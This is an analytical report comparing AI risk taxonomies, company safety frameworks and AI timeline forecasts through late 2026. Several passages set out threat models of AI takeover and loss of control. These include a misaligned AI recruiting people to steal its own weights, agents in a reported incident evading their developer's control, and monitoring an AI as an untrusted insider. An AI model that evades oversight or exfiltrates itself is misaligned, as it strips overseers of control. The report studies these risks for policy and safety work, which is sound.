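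Amodei built his January essay around a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, and a national security adviser has to work out what to worry about. The country might be hostile. If it follows orders, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator might use it to seize power. Even if it only trades peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. Its inventions might also change the world fast enough to destabilise it. The later dangers could remain after people had dealt with the earlier ones, so making AI well behaved might not be enough.

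*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's list. It groups risks by who, if anyone, intends harm, because stopping a hostile person and stopping a hostile AI take different precautions. In *misuse*, a user tells the AI to do something harmful that its developer did not intend. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm.

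Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. By their definitions, the same failure would be misuse if a user had ordered it, misalignment if the agent had known that its developer would not want it, and a structural risk if several companies' agents had each behaved sensibly but together overloaded the line. It may be hard to establish what an AI knew, and they use "know" very broadly. If training has led a model to believe honestly that a harmful act is good, they still count the result as misalignment.

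Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sets aside two of its four areas of risk, mistakes and structural risks. The company expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it in stages, works well when there is no adversary. It considers structural risks a much bigger category, but addressing them often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. This is a fair way for a company to plan its technical research, but a government could not plan the same way, because it would be ignoring the risks that companies are least able to handle.

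The *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks by how they arise. *Malicious use* covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* cover unreliable output and loss of control. *Systemic risks* result from the widespread use of capable AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices. This edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI ability, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition included.

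Two older lists focus more on institutions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts dangers by cause. It treats competition as a separate cause, because competition can push companies and armies to use unsafe AI or hand control to AI. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms by who caused them, whether those people acted together and whether they intended the harm.

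| List | What decides the category | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | What could still go wrong after people had dealt with other dangers | Autonomy risks; misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects |
| Shah and colleagues | Who means harm, and so which precautions would help | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes (outside their scope); structural risks (outside their scope) |
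| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm comes about | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether the cause is intent, competition, accident or the AI itself | Malicious use; AI race; organisational risks; rogue AIs |
| Critch and Russell | Which people are behind the harm, and whether they meant it | Diffusion of responsibility; effects bigger than expected; effects worse than expected; wilful indifference; criminal weaponisation; state weaponisation |

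Gradual disempowerment is hard to place on a list that starts from hostile intent, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. It fits well under Hendrycks and colleagues' "AI race" category and Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" category. For Shah and colleagues it would be a structural risk, which puts it outside their scope. Amodei splits disempowerment between three categories. AI systems could take power from people, governments could take it by force, or a few very rich people could control policy once ordinary workers had lost their economic leverage. These call for different remedies, but the results might be much the same for citizens.

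### What companies and lawmakers track

Lists of this kind don't bind anyone by themselves. A *safety framework* is closer to a rule, because in it an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which precautions each one requires.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds. The first two, described earlier, cover known and new biological and chemical weapons. The third applies when people rely so heavily on an AI system, and give it so much access, that it could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth applies when AI can automate research in a field such as weapons, robotics or AI itself.

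A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses it if AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double the rate it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold.

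None of the four thresholds is for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic's models have become very good at them. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

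Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also assesses loss of control, in which it includes the automation of AI research. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) names nearly the same four risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

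California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves an AI giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

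| Framework | Risks it names | Coups by insiders | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | In its recommendations for the whole industry | No category |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No category | No category |
| Google | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No category | No category |
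| EU Code | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Only as "concentration of power", on a longer list of examples | Only in part, through the same longer list |
| SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised attacks and crimes by AI; AI that evades control | No category | No category |

The word "catastrophic" also covers very different amounts of harm. SB 53 sets its threshold at about 50 casualties. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic means existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. So a company could truthfully report a low catastrophic risk under its own definition while its models posed a substantial one under SB 53's.

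### Why coups and slow decline are mostly missing

The people who compile these lists know about both coups and gradual disempowerment. The writing group for the report by Bengio and colleagues included Davidson and Hadshar, two of the researchers behind Forethought's work on coups, and two of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment. Neither danger has its own section in the report. The omissions have more to do with the purpose of the lists than with ignorance of the dangers.

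Safety frameworks rely on thresholds for individual models. A company can test whether a model helps people make a weapon, but no test of one model can show that citizens are losing influence because firms and governments use thousands of them. OpenAI's framework tracks only harms that are measurable and either immediate or irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual disempowerment could become irreversible, but nobody knows how to measure one model's share of it. SB 53 covers only harm from a "single incident", which excludes gradual disempowerment. These limits are sensible for rules about models, but they leave the problem to labour, tax and election law, where few people are working on it as an AI risk.

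Companies could do more about coups by insiders, because a coup may depend on a few people's access to one company's models. A coup led by the head of an AI company also shows a gap in DeepMind's definitions. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent, but if the chief executive is behind the plan, the harm may be what the developer intends. Such a coup isn't a structural risk either, since a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues do say that their areas are not exhaustive. Reducing the number of people who can access a model's inner workings on their own, which is one of their security measures, would still help.

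Anthropic goes furthest on the risk from insiders. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, every company in the industry have controls that bind everyone, "up to and including the company’s CEO", but says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations alone. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from Claude's published constitution. The search could reveal an attempt to plant a secret loyalty in a model. The plan's weakness is that the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board, an independent trust and at least 200 employees see the full assessments, which makes a cover-up harder, but most of them can't block a decision.

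SB 53 does little here. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the early stages of an executive coup may be lawful.

### Different meanings of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In February they judged that existing systems were not capable of this. The EU Code defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists warning signs, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

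The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. Bengio and colleagues describe an outcome and assess the evidence that it could happen. The Code tells companies what to look for before releasing a model, so it has to cover failures that someone could still reverse. A company could therefore agree with Bengio and colleagues that its models could not cause a disaster and still have to assess those models for loss of control.

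The Hugging Face incident fits the Code's definition, because OpenAI could not direct its agents reliably and could not shut down an attack it hadn't noticed. It doesn't fit the stricter definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it had traced the attack to them. The agents did evade control in SB 53's sense, but the damage was far too small to count as a catastrophe under that law.

The term "systemic risk" causes similar confusion. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses it for the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A biological attack therefore counts as a systemic risk under the Act but as malicious use in the report.

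Earlier lists were narrower. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind sorted published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe by the technical fault involved and how it leads to catastrophe. In *specification gaming*, the training process rewards behaviour that the developers don't want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it rewards the right behaviour, but the AI learns a different goal, as did the agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin. The catastrophe then comes either from an AI that seeks power or from many systems interacting badly. The account the group favoured combined both faults with an AI that seeks power and hides its intentions.

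Several of the same researchers worked on DeepMind's 2025 list, which puts specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation under misalignment and adds misuse alongside it. That division is better for a company deciding whom to guard against. The 2022 list is still more useful for designing training, because better feedback would help with specification gaming, while goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training situations.

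### One case under every list

Shah and colleagues give an example that falls into more than one of their own risk categories, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help steal its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run copies of the model without the developer's safeguards.

| List or framework | Where the case belongs |
|---|---|
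| Amodei | Autonomy risks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment and misuse |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions and malicious use |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs and malicious use, plus organisational risks if the company's security was poor |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected (the developer) and criminal weaponisation (the recruit) |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
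| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Cyberattacks, if the AI hacks its way out |
| Google | Loss of control, plus cyberattacks if there is hacking |
| EU Code | Loss of control, plus cyberattacks if there is hacking |
| SB 53 | Evading control, if the incident could cause enough harm |

In Amodei's misuse categories, the AI does as people ask, so he would probably treat a person recruited by an AI as the AI's tool. He notes in a footnote that AI systems could manipulate people or pay them. Critch and Russell, by contrast, classify risks by people's responsibility, so an AI that tries to escape appears only as an error by its makers.

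A company that chooses a single category could overlook half of the precautions. Shah and colleagues recommend using precautions from both categories. A company could treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access, and also ensure no employee can copy the weights alone. The AI would then have to recruit at least two people, and each attempt would give someone another chance to report it.

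### Why the risks don't add up

Because the categories overlap, adding up the risk in each overstates the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe involving misuse is 4%, the chance of one involving misalignment is 5%, and the chance of one involving both, as in DeepMind's example, is 3%. Adding 4% and 5% counts the mixed cases twice, so the total is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6%. Someone who didn't know the size of the overlap could say only that the total was between 5% and 9%.

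Combining the lists can count the same danger more than once, because it appears under different names. Amodei puts AI takeover under autonomy risks, Shah and colleagues under misalignment, Bengio and colleagues under malfunctions, and Hendrycks and colleagues under rogue AIs.

The benefits of precautions can't be added together either. If every mixed case needs both a malicious person and a misaligned AI, preventing all misuse would cut the total from 6% to 2%, and preventing all misalignment instead would cut it to 1%. Two safety programmes could therefore correctly report reductions of 4 and 5 points, which sum to more than the 6-point total because both figures include the mixed cases.

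### Remedies that make other risks worse

A precaution against one danger can also increase another. In the closing section of his January essay, Amodei worries that taking the time to build AI carefully could let autocracies overtake democracies. He thought then that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would carry on. He proposed denying them advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use part of that lead to work on safety.

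If democracies were 12 months ahead and waited three months before each new generation of AI, they would lose their lead after four generations unless their rivals slowed down too. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he proposed trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he still wanted to restrict chip exports, but he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

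Amodei treats staying ahead as protection against conquest, but Hendrycks and colleagues count the AI race itself as a source of catastrophe. Both can be right, because a country with a secure lead has time to be careful but has reason to cut corners if its lead is narrow. The strategy therefore depends on how large the lead is and whether leaders use the time it gives them to work on safety.

Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic argues in its policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weak protections went ahead. Yet Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A company that pauses releases loses sales, but it can keep developing models internally, so it gives up less of its technical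 lead than it would by stopping research.

Limits on access create another conflict. Shah and colleagues suggest offering dangerous abilities only to vetted users, which makes misuse harder. But if very few people can use the strongest AI, they have the kind of advantage a coup would require. Outside auditors and several independent groups of vetted users would reduce that danger, though the abilities could also leak from each extra group.

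Amodei's other main example is terrorism, where he fears that an overreaction to the threat of biological attacks could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". Some precautions carry much more of this risk than others. Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences affects a small number of customers. Classifiers affect far more people because they scan conversations with AI models, but they can block an answer without reporting anyone to the police. A law that made AI companies store every conversation and give the government access would also let the government identify its critics. Legislators could set limits on such access now, when they have time to debate them, rather than in the weeks after an attack.

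## How soon: the timeline caveats and the record of forecasts

The time lawmakers have for such debates depends on when powerful AI arrives. Researchers call an estimate of that date a *timeline*. Most published timelines are heavily hedged, but some are now old enough to check against what has happened.

### Amodei's one to two years

In January 2026, Amodei assumed that there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, and that many of its effects on society would come later. He also thought AI might be one to two years away from building its own successors without human help.

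The first estimate is hard to prove wrong. "A decent chance" might mean 20% or 50%, so he could have been right even if nothing has happened by January 2028. The "very strong chance" is easier to check, although he doesn't say how many years "a few" is.

By June, Amodei considered powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. The one-to-two-year window ran from January 2027 to January 2028 in his January estimate and from June 2027 to June 2028 in his June one, so it moved five months later in five months. A forecast that is pushed back as fast as time passes deserves suspicion, but two estimates are too few to show a pattern, and June's "likely" is a stronger claim than January's "a decent chance". The June forecast is also conditional, so a slowdown in progress would not refute it.

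### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more specific. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence, within months of one another in 2027.

The scenario was presented as very uncertain. It described the course of events that seemed most likely, not the date by which powerful AI seemed to have even odds of arriving. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. With these invented numbers, 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is a 55% chance that powerful AI arrives after 2029.

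Revisions to such forecasts are easy to misreport. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that articles in The Guardian and elsewhere had made substantial errors.

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group that expected slower progress, three of the authors moved towards its later dates during 2025, and two of them moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new dates for the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave this a 50% chance of happening, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from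 early 2032 to mid-2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained in August how to calculate a forecast date for an automated coder. The calculation assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guess was that *u* was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of about 20. On those estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

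The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo thought *u* could be as low as about 1.04, a figure from a METR study. In that case *u* − 1 starts at 0.04, and the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Halstead also thought their full model was too confident, and gave a 20% chance that an automated coder would not arrive before 2035.

In November the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate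 all white-collar work before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Under their models, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

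METR would not have been surprised, however, by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same 80% share would mean an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. It is still better evidence than a company's claims about itself, and it suggests that Anthropic's experience differs from that of Google, which reported no significant acceleration. But it is weak grounds for moving a forecast by a year or more. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

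### How the scenario has fared

The same group has graded *AI 2027* against events. In April it judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August about 70–90% as fast. Some of that increase may be because the August grading left out older predictions about benchmarks and computing power in 2025.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading AI companies' security was weaker than OpenBrain's. The largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI.

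In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes that *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. He counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, though he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors. Even if the scenario is right about 2026, it could be wrong about 2027, because its boldest claims concern what happens once AI does the research.

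### The arithmetic of time horizons

Many short timelines draw on a single measure, a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI itself is usually several times faster. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI agent on the same tasks six times. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

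In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues estimated the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

If a horizon starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). In a year, a two-hour horizon grows to about six and a half hours if it doubles every seven months, and to about 20 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. The next table shows how long a 27-hour horizon would take to reach the length of some longer tasks.

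| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 2 months | 4 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

The 27-hour and 50-minute figures are not strictly comparable, because METR measured the later one on newer and harder tasks. It had warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

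An error in the horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, that would shift the dates by only about four months. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also found that enlarging the set of tasks barely changed the long-run doubling time, which was about 196 days.

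Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, though. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated early progress, but it can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

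A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidy. Each has clear instructions and an automatic score, and the people METR timed had little background for the tasks, like new employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

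A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so horizons on real work would be only 18 months behind if they also doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam reports that from June to October, OpenAI's horizons on real work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If so, the delay keeps getting longer. While that disagreement is open, METR's chart alone is not a sound basis for dating powerful AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

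### Who underestimated progress

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in 6 to 18 months.

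If Todd's rule applied to Amodei's forecast of one to two years, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032. The rule comes from predictions over much shorter periods, so this is only a rough guide.

Todd was among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

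He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although early progress tends to multiply scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same improvement would take a model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

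"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The survey was also fairly close on most of its other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. The record therefore supports people who expected AI's abilities to improve quickly, and it is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy will respond slowly.

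Forecasters can also correct themselves too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original 24, although the harder tasks may make it an underestimate on the old scale. Forecasts of a slowdown have done worse so far. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year, but in November there was no sign of this slowdown.

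### Caveats with a short life

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report listed projects lasting several days and mathematics that needs new insight among the things AI could not yet do. By November AI had done both. Models can complete 27-hour tasks, equivalent to more than three eight-hour working days, though only about half the time. Todd wrote in October that AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematics problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a feat was about 2054.

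The report's statements were about the AI of early 2026, and they may well have been right when its experts wrote them. But a reader who was reassured by them in November would have been badly misled. Statements about what AI can't do should be dated, and anyone using one to dismiss a threat model should check whether it is still true. Amodei's caveat that powerful AI could be "considerably further out" doesn't go out of date in this way, but it becomes less plausible if the milestones on the way keep arriving early.

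### What a later date would change

More time before powerful AI helps only if people use it to prepare. Defenders could reduce the risk of misuse by fixing software, stockpiling protective equipment and passing laws on DNA orders. The cyber part of the misuse threat model doesn't depend on powerful AI, so it would not be delayed if powerful AI arrived later.

Extra time would allow more alignment research to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but a long delay could make some of that research obsolete. Current evidence about personas and reward-seeking comes from language models. If developers build powerful AI on a different design, such as the one LeCun proposed, researchers might have to start again on many questions. Powerful AI could also arrive more abruptly after a long delay. If the delay were due to a missing idea, companies might build more data centres while they looked for it,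 and could then run far more copies of the AI as soon as they found it.

The date also affects who has the best AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an estimate that Chinese models were about four months behind American ones in August, though they suspect the real gap is larger. Nobody can say which country or company will lead in 2035, or who will run it. The date matters for coups too. Armies would still be made up mostly of people in 2028, but by 2040 they might have replaced many soldiers with robots, which would make a coup easier unless governments had settled whom the robots obey.

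Gradual disempowerment depends more on when firms and governments adopt AI than on when a laboratory first builds it. Slower progress would give workers more time to retrain and voters more time to pass taxes on AI. But weaker AI can start the process, and people might have lost much of their influence by the time powerful AI arrives.

When AI builds AI, how long the process takes matters more than when it starts. If the milestones in *AI 2027* came in 2035 but were still only months apart, governments would have no more time to react between them than in the original scenario.

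A later arrival date for powerful AI therefore does not by itself mean a smaller risk. As an invented example, suppose two forecasters agree that powerful AI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and that it has a 90% chance of arriving by 2045. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, and the other gives it 10%. The risk from powerful AI up to 2029 is then 5% for the first forecaster and 1% for the second, but the risk up to 2045 is 9% for both. The second forecaster can worry much less about this decade, but the 9% falls only if people use the extra years to reduce the 10% chance of catastrophe.

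### Evidence that would settle the dates

The best evidence would come from comparing AI performance on test tasks and real work. Evaluators inside several AI companies could measure time horizons on the companies' ordinary projects every few months, using the same definitions. If those horizons doubled about every four months, short timelines would look much more plausible. If they kept falling further behind the test results, Naam would be right that the charts mislead.

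The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will also be a useful test, since it includes a specific year and a definition of what would count. Its weak point is the condition that nobody deliberately slows development much. Anthropic has already delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could blame such delays, although a six-week delay at one company couldn't account for a two-year miss. They could prevent that argument by stating now how far each month of deliberate slowdown should move their date.

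Anthropic could also let METR publish the redacted evidence once it was too old to help competitors. Other researchers could then check whether the pace of progress had doubled and whether AI was the reason.

Company leaders could make their forecasts easier to score by attaching probabilities to their dates instead of using phrases such as "a decent chance". Readers learn little from one miss on an 80% forecast, because one in five such forecasts should fail. But if only three of a forecaster's ten separate 80% forecasts come true, readers know how much to discount the eleventh.

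## If progress stalls: which risks remain

The forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive all depend on AI continuing to improve. In a *stall*, AI would stop improving or improve far more slowly, and people might live for many years with roughly the AI they already have. Most threat models barely cover this case, but it matters because the total risk includes the chance of harm if progress turns out not to be fast.

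### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The premise that AI keeps improving combines several claims. Shah and colleagues list five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan and give evidence for each. They say what goes wrong if the first or the last is false. The consequences given here for the other three are inferred from their reasoning.

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep making AI more capable by using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Shah and colleagues know of no mature rival approach, and a new one would have to compete with huge investments in the current one. If progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but their plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because the danger would shrink too. If a new approach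 replaced the current one, they would have to rethink the plan from the start.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that AI will not stop improving at human level, and finds no principled reason why it would. The best chess program has a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. The plan therefore uses AI to help supervise AI that is more capable than its human supervisors. If AI did stop at human level, people could understand and check any single piece of its work, so some of these supervision tools would be unnecessary. People might still need help with the volume, since AI of human ability can run in huge numbers and at high speed.

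A third assumption is that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive. Forecasts vary widely, and a review of 95 predictions made before 2015 could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'. The plan therefore favours precautions that companies can add to existing systems at short notice. If such AI were certain to be decades away, slower research that might give stronger guarantees would deserve more of the effort.

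Shah and colleagues also think AI research done by AI could plausibly accelerate progress. They use a growth model in which doubling the research effort eventually produces *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency also doubles the research effort. Progress then keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The best data come from computer chess and give an *r* of 0.83, so each doubling would lead to a further gain of only 2^0.83 ≈ 1.8 times. But the margin of error includes values above 1, and estimates for other kinds of software are no more conclusive. If acceleration were impossible, people would have more time to react, and it would be less urgent to hand safety research over to AI.

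Finally, they assume that general ability will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. Large leaps are rare in the history of technology. Researchers have also predicted models' scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points, using models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Narrow skills sometimes appear suddenly, but they almost never go from guesswork to over 90% accuracy in one step. If this assumption is false, companies cannot count on finding flaws by testing each generation of models, and protecting against what might come next could become too expensive.

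Shah and colleagues' reassuring claim about a stall in AI progress applies only if the stall comes before AI can cause severe harm. AI may already have passed that point for cyberattacks, since OpenAI has judged that its Astra model can break into many well-protected systems. A stall in December 2026 would leave that ability in place.

### Scenarios in which progress slows

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths AI could take. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. They rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. They also estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in 2030.

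| Path to 2030 | Ratings | Software | Mathematics | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 2–3 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress slows | 2–4 | 2 days | 17 days | 3 hours |
| Progress continues | 3–4 | 24 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Progress accelerates | 4–5 | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

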